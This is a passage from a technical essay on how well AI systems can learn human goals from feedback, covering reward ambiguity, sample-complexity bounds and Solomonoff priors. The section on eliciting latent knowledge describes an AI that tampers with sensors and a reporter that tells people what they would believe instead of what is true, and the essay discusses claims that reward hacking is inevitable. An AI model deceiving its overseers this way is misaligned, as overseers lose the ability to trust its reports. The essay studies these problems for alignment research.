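$$\frac{P(p_1,R_1\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(p_2,R_2\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(p_1,R_1)}{P(p_2,R_2)}.$$

In PAC learning, enough labels correct for a bad prior, but here the choice between pairs depends on the prior no matter how much behaviour is observed. This is harmless when predicting what Ana will do next, since all the pairs make the same predictions, but it matters when an assistant uses the reward to act for her.

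Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that learners need *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions form a prior over planner-reward pairs, and learners cannot get them from behaviour alone.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even if the planner is known, behaviour rarely determines a unique reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data of various kinds. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the possible rewards give the same result. For instance, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

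*Potential shaping* is also harmless. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. No action can affect that term, so every policy keeps its rank.

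A third kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and each is worth 1. Rewards of 11 for X and −9 for Y have the same average, so demonstrations of the best policy fit them as well as they fit the true rewards. Now suppose X happens 90% of the time after deployment. The action is still worth 1, but its average reward is 9 under the mistaken rewards. If the mistaken rewards were instead −9 for X and 11 for Y, the average would be −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently.

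Comparisons can be more informative when raters make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, so a learner can infer the size of the difference from the error rate. If raters compare stretches of behaviour of every length, including none at all, and the learner knows how error rates depend on reward, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. They even determine any constant added to every step's reward, because it adds more to the total for longer stretches. Raters who never make mistakes reveal only how the options rank. From a ranking of three results, a learner cannot tell whether a guaranteed middle result is better than an even gamble between the best and the worst.

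All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely match such a model perfectly. If the learner knows neither a person's goal nor how that person chooses, the ambiguity in Ana's case returns, and it does harm even if the environment never changes.

### The two reporters

The same problem arises when people label facts instead of revealing what they want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model takes a camera's video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.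 To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering in some form.

The obvious remedy is to train an additional part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide correct labels only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The *direct translator* converts the model's own information about the diamond into an answer.
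- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so training gives them the same score in those cases. They differ when a plan fools people, which is when people would want a reporter. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, training marks the direct translator wrong on those 50 and the human simulator right on all 10,000. Like the fully rational account of Ana, the human simulator treats a person's judgement as correct by definition.

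However, someone may know where the diamond actually is even when an observer of the video does not. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to use this. First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts. Second, AI assistants could teach people new concepts, but teaching them everything the prediction model has learned might take far more computation than training the model did. Third, people could adopt the best predictive model that a computer can find, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

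Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they find one consistent scenario, however unlikely, in which it fails. They claim only that nobody has a good reason to rule out training producing the human simulator, not that it usually would.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that something similar is likely, using the example of a chatbot with a separate component that learns to predict human approval from the model's internal information. The model already represents what the user believes, so checking an answer against those beliefs is about as simple as checking it against the model's own, and the user's beliefs predict approval better. This argument applies to a component trained from scratch. The post also notes that language models are first trained on human text, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well.

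### Assuming how people err

The most direct reply is to give the learner a model of human mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets their program infer a person's goal from a failed plan, whereas a learner that assumed perfect planning might infer that the person wanted to fail.

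This resolves the ambiguity, because fixing the planner rules out most pairs. But the assumption has to be right about systematic mistakes, and more data can make a wrong assumption more harmful. Suppose a learner assumes that people choose wrongly at random 10% of the time, and starts with odds of 99 to 1 that Ana wants the cheaper coffee. Each time she mistakenly buys the expensive packet, those odds fall by a factor of nine. After three purchases, the odds are about 7 to 1 that she wants the expensive one, and each further purchase makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

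Poor predictions of behaviour may expose a bad error model, but a good fit does not show that the reward is right. Christiano argues that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full model of human error to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

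Developers could also ask Ana what she wants. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out something the other allows. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from several environments may help more.

These gains do not answer Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, because the policy they consider already covers everything Ana would do in any situation, including what she would say. If she says she wants the cheapest coffee, one explanation is that she does, and another is that she wants expensive coffee but likes to sound thrifty. Almost everyone would rightly reject the second explanation, but they would be assuming that people are usually sincere about what groceries they want. Combining feedback works in practice because people make assumptions like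 this about which kind of feedback to trust on which topic.

Information about how people reach their decisions tells us more about their goals than their behaviour alone does. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have estimated from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If her decision procedure were a program, one could check whether it calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But this requires knowing which quantity in the program represents that chance, which is much harder to establish in a brain.

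### Inferring goals from competence

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, holds that behaviour alone is sufficient, and proposes a different use of simplicity. Roughly, a proposed goal scores highly if it is simple to state, the person achieves it well, and achieving it that well takes a complicated policy.

For example, suppose the aim and rules of chess take 10,000 bits to describe, and any policy that wins as often as a certain strong player takes at least 900,000. "Win at chess" then scores about 890,000. "Do exactly what this player does" scores about zero, because stating the goal takes as many bits as describing the policy. "Lose at chess" scores below zero, because very simple policies lose at least as often as this player does. A reward that is always zero scores at most zero, because every policy achieves it equally well.

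This criterion eliminates all the degenerate pairs and also distinguishes a goal from its opposite, which simplicity alone could not do. It works by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, which is still a normative assumption but a far weaker one than a detailed model of human error.

This scoring method is less useful for small, systematic mistakes. The goal "low prices, but the bigger packet of coffee" takes slightly longer to state than "low prices", and achieving it as well as Ana does takes slightly more complexity, so the two goals get similar scores. Kosoy expects precise answers only as the person approaches ideal competence, but an assistant can do little to improve on a perfectly competent person. A proposed alignment method, *Physicalist Superimitation*, would give the assistant an advantage in computing power, but Kosoy warns that errors in the inferred goal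 might cancel that advantage when people have limited competence. Even in the ideal case, Kosoy's original conjecture that behaviour would essentially determine the goal turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true.

### Using knowledge of people

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can learn these judgements as facts about people. For example, it can predict that almost anyone would call Ana's choice of coffee a mistake, and that she would agree once she saw the price per gram.

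For everyday cases this is the best of the replies. Instead of describing every human bias, developers need only a short rule, such as "count as a mistake whatever people would agree was a mistake if they knew the facts", and pretraining supplies the details. The rule is still a normative assumption, because nothing in the pretraining text forces a model to treat people's judgements as correct instead of just predicting them. But it is much more reasonable than assuming that human errors are random, and people can read it and argue about it. It gives no clear answer where people disagree about what is rational.

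The rule also depends on the words "if they knew the facts". Without them, it rewards whatever people would approve of, as the human simulator does. Knowing a lot about people makes it easier to predict what they would believe after watching a doctored video, so pretraining can make both reporters easier to learn. Human writing also describes many frauds that fooled people before they were discovered, so a pretrained model very likely represents the difference between what is true and what people believe. But if the feedback covers only cases in which nobody was fooled, it cannot determine which of the two the model will report.

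## How many comparisons the intended objective costs

Even when feedback distinguishes the intended goal from its rivals, identifying that goal may take more feedback than anyone can collect. Several recent papers try to prove lower bounds for alignment itself, rather than for problems like learning parities or finding cliques.

The preference datasets described in four 2026 papers range from about 7,000 to 385,000 comparisons. *RightDiff*, which trains a reward model, pools about 109,000 from four public sources on conversation, mathematics and code. *EnGRICH* uses 60,000, of which 12,000 come with critiques derived from human ones. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* collects 6,858 votes from users who compared websites built by AI models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, has 385,000, but its makers inferred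 them from the scores and timestamps of Reddit comments. Developers' private collections may be much larger.

### Weak labels on rare cases

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers two possible goals that differ only on a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, the hard cases. On these cases, answer A is better under the first goal and answer B under the second. Raters pick A with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ if the first goal is the intended one, and $1/2-\varepsilon$ if the second is. On all other cases the labels are coin tosses, which doesn't matter because the two goals agree there. Cases arrive at random, and the learner may ask for a comparison on each. Acting on the wrong goal loses an average reward of $\gamma$.

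After $n$ cases, any learner's expected loss under at least one of the two goals is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The proof measures how fast evidence accumulates. A vote for A on a hard case multiplies the odds of the first goal by $(1/2+\varepsilon)/(1/2-\varepsilon)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. If the first goal is right, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

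$$2\varepsilon\ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}=\kappa(\varepsilon).$$

Only a fraction $\alpha$ of cases are hard, so $n$ cases provide at most $n\alpha\kappa$ of information (KL divergence) on average, whatever the learner asks. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any method of choosing between two equally likely hypotheses therefore errs with probability at least $\frac14e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$. Each error incurs a loss of $\gamma$.

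If one case in a thousand is hard and raters split 55–45 on those cases, then $\alpha=0.001$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, and $\kappa=0.1\times\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.0201$. Lowering the floor by a factor of $e$ then takes about 50,000 comparisons, and lowering it to 1% of $\gamma$ takes about 160,000.

Gaikwad's abstract states that any learner needs exponentially many samples, $\exp(n\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. The theorem does not show this. The $n$ in that expression is itself the number of samples, and the floor *shrinks* exponentially as $n$ grows. For a target loss $\eta$, the bound requires only

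$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{\gamma}{4\eta}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, $\kappa$ is about $8\varepsilon^2$. The number of comparisons needed therefore scales as the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ for noisy labels, divided by how often the hard cases come up. This number can be large, but it is not exponential in any parameter.

The abstract also compares the raters to a broken compass that points the wrong way in some regions. In the formal model, labels favour "the truly better action" with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ under one goal and $1/2-\varepsilon$ under the other. If "better" means better according to whichever goal is right, raters lean towards A equally under both goals, and no number of labels can separate the two. The calculation of $\kappa$ needs the labels to differ, so the phrase has to refer to A throughout, which means that raters lean towards the right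 answer under either goal. The number of comparisons in the theorem is therefore the number needed when labels are weak, whereas labels that mislead can make the goals impossible to tell apart.

### What a flag or a prior would save

Gaikwad also considers a *calibration oracle*, a flag that marks the hard cases. The learner draws cases until it has enough flagged ones, asks for a comparison on each, and takes a majority vote. This requires

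$$T=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

labels, or about 920 for a loss of 1% of $\gamma$ in the example. To find that many hard cases, the learner has to draw about 920,000 cases. The lower bound counts cases drawn too, and it already holds for a learner that knows both candidate goals and therefore knows where they differ. So the flag does not overcome the bound. It spares raters from judging the other 919,000 cases, which is still a large saving, since unlabelled cases cost little.

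With a slightly inaccurate flag, the learner needs many more labels. Suppose the flag marks every hard case but also 1% of the ordinary ones. Only one flagged case in 11 is hard, which dilutes the raters' lean by a factor of 11. If nothing else distinguishes the hard flagged cases from the ordinary ones, the vote needs 121 times as many labels, about 111,000. Gaikwad's formula for imperfect flags omits this dilution and accounts only for hard cases that the flag misses.

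The theorem treats the two goals as equally likely at the start. A learner whose prior favours the right goal by 1,000 to 1 is in about the same position as one that began with even odds and has seen 344,000 cases, more than three times the number in the *RightDiff* pool. Pretraining could provide a prior of this kind. If the prior favours the wrong goal by the same margin, the learner needs about 344,000 cases to reach even odds.

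The table applies the example to the datasets above, using only their sizes. The last column assumes even odds at the start and a learner that can identify which cases are hard.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Expected hard cases | Gaikwad's floor, as a share of $\gamma$ | Chance that a majority vote picks the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | 6,858 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | 60 | 7.5% | 22% |
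| *RightDiff* | 109,000 | 109 | 2.8% | 15% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | 385 | 0.01% | 2.5% |

So this bound matters at realistic budgets, but only for cases that are both rare and weakly labelled. If there were hundreds of unrelated kinds of hard case like this one, a learner with 109,000 comparisons and no useful prior would get about 15% of them wrong. If raters chose correctly 95% of the time, about 380 comparisons would be enough instead of 50,000. Weak preferences seem to be common, since 26% of annotations are ties in the MultiPref comparisons that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses.

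These errors would hardly show in average scores. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so getting every hard case wrong lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. The errors are serious only if a mistake on a hard case does far more damage than a mistake elsewhere.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) uses related tools to give upper and lower bounds on what feedback can achieve. In its model, people's values shape their internal judgements, which then shape their visible feedback, and the capacity of this channel appears in both bounds. Raters whose judgements don't clearly distinguish two goals give little information per label, even if they report those judgements perfectly.

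### Goals that can settle any pair either way

Gaikwad's learner chooses between two goals, whereas Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask which classes of goals a learner can handle. In their setting, a goal classifies each response to each prompt as good or bad. A *base model*, the pretrained model from which training on feedback starts, writes $k$ responses to each of $m$ prompts, and error-free labels show which are good. The learner then gets a new prompt with $k$ new responses and has to pick a good one. They assume the base model produces a good response with probability at least $p$ on practically every prompt.

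The *alignment dimension* of a class of goals is the largest number $d$ of response pairs such that, for each of the $2^d$ ways of choosing one response from every pair, some goal in the class marks all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of samples is enough for the whole class if and only if this dimension is finite.

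The lower bound works as follows:

1. Take $d$ pairs that the class can settle in every way. Two pairs for the same prompt never share a response, since one pair could then require it to be good while the other required it to be bad.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which response is good. Choose prompts in proportion to their number of pairs, and let the base model pick a random pair and then a random member of it. Half of its responses are good, so it is a fairly capable model.
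3. The training data contain $mk$ responses, so they reveal the coin tosses for at most $mk$ pairs.
4. If $d\ge4mk^2$, there is at least a 3/4 chance that all $k$ new responses come from pairs the learner has never seen. Whatever it picks is then bad half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8.

This average is over the coin tosses, so at least one goal must cause an error that large. When the dimension is infinite, we can choose $d$ greater than $4mk^2$ for any $m$ and $k$.

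The positive result relies on a tournament. The learner uses the training data to learn to tell the good response from the bad one in a mixed pair. It then compares every pair of the $k$ new responses and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose $B$ of the new responses are bad and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly. Then each good response has at least $B$ wins because it beats all the bad ones, while a bad response has at most $B-1$ because it can beat only the other bad ones.

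Finding a good response can be far easier than learning the goal. For example, every prompt might have two possible responses: a referral to an expert, which is always acceptable, and a direct answer, which is acceptable on only some prompts, with no pattern. No finite sample is enough to learn which direct answers are acceptable. But a learner can choose the referral whenever the base model offers it, and otherwise the direct answer, which must be acceptable if any offered response is. The alignment dimension here is zero, and the learner needs no labels. A learner that picks any goal that fits its labels, and then any response that is good under that goal, can fail on half of all prompts.

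These theorems establish whether a class is learnable but leave largely open how many comparisons learning it takes. Suppose the base model succeeds 10% of the time and the learner may fail on 1% of prompts. The tournament then needs 53 responses per prompt, and its comparisons may be wrong on only about one in 276,000 pairs, mixed or unmixed. For a class of dimension 10, the upper bound is about 2.8 million labelled prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the lower bound at the same $k$ is less than one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open both the best possible rate and the more realistic case in which raters only say which of two responses they prefer.

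If the 109,000 *RightDiff* pairs came with a good-or-bad label for each response, the argument would require a class of goals that can settle about 1.7 million pairs independently. A large neural network can very probably represent such a class. The argument would then show that the network would fail to learn *some* goal it can represent from this data, which is a much weaker claim than that it would fail to learn people's goals.

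The definition of learnability also requires one sample size that works for every goal in the class. The class of all goals that a computer program can express has infinite alignment dimension, so the theorem rules out such a guarantee for it. A guarantee is still possible if the sample size can depend on how much prior weight the learner gives the intended goal. For example, if that weight is $2^{-20}$ and the base model succeeds half the time, the Occam bound from the noiseless case gives about 3,700 prompts with 11 labelled responses each, for 1% error and 99% confidence, if computing time does not matter.

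### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts communication instead of labels. A group of $N$ agents, some human and some AI, must agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states, such as all possible prompts with their contexts. Each agent has a prior over the states and some private information. The agents announce their expected values and update on what they hear. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$.

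In the worst case, Nayebi proves, any method of communication needs on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{bits}.$$

Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and the bound includes this many bits for each pair of agents on each objective. Because the bound is proportional to $M$, agreeing on one objective does not, in the worst case, help the agents agree on another.

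There is also an upper bound of order

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\ \text{messages}.$$

The first term counts the messages agents need to reach a common prior. While they still disagree, at least one of every $N$ or so announcements must surprise some agent and let it rule out more states. Each agent can do this fewer than $D$ times, so about $N^2D$ messages per objective are enough. The second term comes from an argument Scott Aaronson developed in 2005 for a single objective. Once the agents share a prior, their estimates behave like a random walk with steps of about $\varepsilon$. The walk cannot go on for long because the estimates have to stay between 0 and 1.

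A common prior would remove the first term. Nayebi measures the distance $\nu$ between two priors by adding up the differences in probability over all states. One of his lower bounds covers methods in which agents first construct a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's probabilities by more than a constant factor. They need on the order of

$$MN^2\left(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

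This looks impractical for language. Even ten-word prompts from a 1,000-word vocabulary give $10^{30}$ states. With $\nu=0.1$, two agents would need about $4\times10^{29}$ bits for one objective. A model trained on human text may have a prior close to people's, but $\nu$ would have to be around $10^{-30}$ for this term to be negligible.

However, agents rarely need exactly the same prior. If two priors are at distance $\nu$, the expected values they give to any objective differ by at most $\nu/2$. Agents with $\nu=0.01$ therefore start within 0.005 of each other on every objective, at least until private information makes their expectations diverge. The term $D\nu$ comes from one particular way of reaching agreement, which people who work together do not usually use.

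### Whether to align on few objectives

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek consensus on a small set of objectives. The general lower bound only modestly supports this. For two agents and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is about 27 bits per objective, ignoring constants. The *RightDiff* comparisons carry at most 109,000 bits, enough to meet the bound for about 4,100 objectives. The number of objectives becomes a problem in itself only when it is astronomically large, as when every state has its own objective.

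The number of comparisons needed rises quickly with the number of agents. With 100 agents, each objective takes about 66,000 bits, so 109,000 comparisons would not be enough for two objectives. But training on feedback usually pools the raters' labels without making every rater agree with every other, so it does not need these extra comparisons.

It is also unclear how relevant the model is to learning goals. Every agent in it can already evaluate every objective, so the agents disagree about facts. Describing an AI that does not know what people want requires including their wishes in the state, which makes $D$ larger still. The agents can also meet the criterion just as well if the people adopt the AI's view.

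Nayebi's figures for agents with limited computing power are larger. Two agents with a common prior, one objective and tolerances of 1/2 might make around $10^{10^{13}}$ calls to basic subroutines. This is an upper bound for a protocol in which the agents imitate ideal Bayesian reasoners, so it does not show that agreement is hard to reach by other methods.

Another lower bound is that protocols based on sampling need about $1/\nu$ samples to detect a difference of $\nu$ between priors. Nayebi takes $\nu$ to be of order $e^{-D}$, which makes the number of samples exponential in $D$, and concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable. But a difference that small changes the expected value of an objective by at most about $e^{-D}$, far below any reasonable tolerance. The argument does show that random sampling misses very rare states, so Nayebi's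 advice to concentrate oversight on the cases that matter most for safety is sound. Following that advice amounts to building the flag in Gaikwad's model.

### From a few requirements to the rest

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, recommend something close to the opposite of a short list. In their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, people express what they want through many specific requirements, called proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of examples and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. Proxies come from a distribution $\mathcal T$, and the aim is to find a rule $h$ with a small

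$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\left[\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\right],$$

which is the chance of violating a random requirement. A system trains on some requirements and should then satisfy others that it has never met.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use driving as an example. A program that imitates people can lower its average error by predicting more exactly where they drive on a wide road, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. Under Aligned-PAC, avoiding hazards is a separate requirement, and good performance on wide roads cannot make up for violating it. Developers can give this requirement as much weight as they like, so the rarity of hazards no longer increases the number of comparisons needed. As with Gaikwad's flag, someone first has to know which hazards to include.

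Checking a finished model takes relatively few examples. If a model violates more than 5% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1, with losses measured from 0 to 1, it has at most a 1% chance of passing every test when developers test it on 185 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 6,475 examples in all. To estimate, within $\varepsilon$, how much worse a model does on the full range of requirements than on those it trained on, developers need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh requirements and as many examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

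None of these numbers depends on how many requirements exist, whereas Nayebi's figure grows in proportion to $M$. This is because Nayebi requires agreement on every objective, while Aligned-PAC allows failure on a small share of them. That share could include the requirement people care about most, unless $\mathcal T$ gives it enough weight.

Training is harder to analyse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that trains a model, increases the weight of the requirements it violates, trains another, and then chooses among all the models at random. The method provably satisfies every training requirement if a single model could do so by a margin and each round of training works well. With 100 requirements, 99% confidence and an improvement of 0.1 per round, the theorem requires training about 29,500 models. It gives no guarantee for requirements outside the training set.

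The main question they leave open is how many training requirements are enough for the rest. In the simplest case, where the learner can measure every loss exactly, the noiseless Occam argument applies with requirements in place of labelled examples. The figures for 1% violations and 99% confidence are therefore the same as for labels: about 1,850 training requirements if a rule that satisfies them all has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, and about 347,000 if its weight is $2^{-5000}$. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a pretrained network and a realistic set of requirements.

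Writing thousands of varied requirements by hand would be slow, and near-duplicates add little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. The guarantees would then hold for the distribution of requirements the agent produces. If the agent and the model in training both overlook a requirement, for instance because they learned from the same text, it will be missing from both the training set and the tests.

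## A universal simplicity prior

How much feedback a learner needs depends on the prior weight of the intended rule, and nobody can set that weight by hand for a rule they cannot write down. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every purpose, which gives some weight to every rule a computer could follow and more weight to simpler ones.

### Solomonoff's prior and its guarantee

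Let $U$ be a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Its programs are strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. For example, a string of a million zeros has a very short program, but the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than a million bits.

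Now let coin tosses choose the program. A particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so the output begins with $x$ with probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}.$$

This is Solomonoff's prior. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* also defines it by random sampling. After seeing $x$, the predictor gives the next bit $b$ the probability $M(xb)/M(x)$.

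Suppose a program of $K$ bits prints the true sequence. Then $M$ is at least $2^{-K}$ for every beginning of that sequence, however long. Since $M(x_1\dots x_n)$ is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit in turn,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{M(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1})}=\log_2\frac{1}{M(x_1\dots x_n)}\le K.$$

If the predictor always guesses the more probable bit, it is wrong only when it gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore adds at least 1 to the sum, so it makes at most $K$ mistakes in total. If the data are partly random and a $K$-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K$, or about $0.35K$.

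The same bound holds for labels, with $K$ now the length of the shortest program that computes the label from the input. Unlike PAC learning, this setting allows inputs from any source and in any order, but the learner has to see the right label after each prediction. No predictor can do much better in general. For example, a string of 1,000 random bits followed by zeros has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, and any predictor gets 500 of those bits wrong on average.

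However, the bound is useful only if $K$ is small, and a program for what people want might have to contain a lot of information about people. If the program is ten million bits long, the guarantee allows ten million mistakes. A predictor that has already been given a large body of human writing does better, because its bound depends (up to logarithmic terms) only on the amount of information that the writing does not supply.

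$K$ also depends on the choice of machine, but switching machines changes it by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The usual reply to concerns about this dependence is that predictors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Another objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and the usual reply is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict because the computable approximations do not always converge.

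### Why no efficient version can learn everything

To see why Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, suppose a program could compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Then another short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. $M$ is uncomputable because no computer can determine in general which programs will eventually print $x$, and so how much weight is still missing from the sum.

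Allowing only programs of at most $\ell$ bits that finish within $t$ steps makes the prior computable, but running them all takes about $2^\ell t$ steps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that such limits typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable.

Cryptography gives a reason to think that no clever shortcut exists. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random cases. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build *pseudorandom functions*. Here a secret key $s$ of $n$ bits selects a function $F_s$, which is easy to compute for anyone who has the key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $F_s$ from a table of coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs itself. This rules out an efficient learner for all efficiently computable rules:

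1. Choose a random key $s$ and label every input $x$ with the single bit $F_s(x)$.
2. Suppose that some efficient learner, after seeing labelled examples, predicts the labels of new inputs with 60% accuracy.
3. Run the same learner on a table of coin tosses. The labels it has seen carry no information about the others, so its accuracy on new inputs is 50%.
4. About a thousand new inputs are enough to tell 60% from 50%. The learner therefore distinguishes $F_s$ from coin tosses, which is impossible.

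With a 256-bit key, about 263 labels would normally determine the key. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most $256 + \ell$ mistakes, where $\ell$ is the length of a program for $F$. An efficient learner would still be guessing after a million labels.

Valiant drew this conclusion in 1984. It covers all learners and holds for uniformly random inputs, whereas the bounds for parity apply only to some kinds of algorithm and those for juntas need specially constructed inputs. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which is unproved and would imply P ≠ NP. It only needs inversion to take more than polynomial time, so it does not rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI disproved in October 2026.

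Conversely, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can extrapolate almost optimally from data produced by any efficient random process. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. Efficient universal prediction and cryptography therefore cannot both be possible.

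This result is less discouraging for learning goals than it sounds, because the hard rules in the proof are ciphers, and a goal that people can pursue and explain to one another is unlikely to be a cipher. A prior could exclude cipher-like rules and lose little of value, but it is difficult to exclude them without also excluding rules that matter.

### Kosoy's search for a tractable prior

Kosoy's agenda includes a search for what she calls a *frugal universal prior*. Such a prior would favour hypotheses that are simple to describe and be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world. For each hypothesis, an algorithm could compute nearly optimal behaviour in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description. An efficient algorithm could also learn which hypothesis is true without losing much reward, at least in worlds where every mistake can be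 undone.

Efficient learning is already possible for some priors, such as those over environments with few states. But these priors usually don't give simpler environments more probability, and they cover far too few environments. A hundred objects that can each be in ten states have $10^{100}$ joint states. Kosoy therefore wants a language for building large models out of parts, in which every model is easy to compute with. She suspects that time limits on ordinary programs work badly because they are unrelated to how the programs are put together.

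Kosoy published three papers in 2026 that achieve something like this for a narrow task, predicting the next symbol of a sequence with no randomness. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity from data compression. The LZ77 method, on which ZIP files are based, cuts a sequence into $m$ pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier.

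To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier place where the current piece occurs, and each place votes for the symbol that came next there. When the winning symbol is wrong, at least half of the places drop out. There are fewer than $n$ places at the start, and at least one of them is right until the piece ends. A piece therefore causes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, plus one for its first symbol, which gives

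$$\text{mistakes}\le m\,(1+\log_2 n).$$

The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01 by repeatedly joining the latest string to the one before it, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Its first million symbols form only 29 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most 607 mistakes on them. The algorithm also stores the pieces instead of the sequence, which keeps its memory small and its running time close to proportional to $n$.

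The cryptographic argument does not contradict this result, because $m$ is large for ciphers. A million bits from a pseudorandom function have a short program but few long repetitions. They form about 50,000 pieces, so the bound exceeds a million mistakes.

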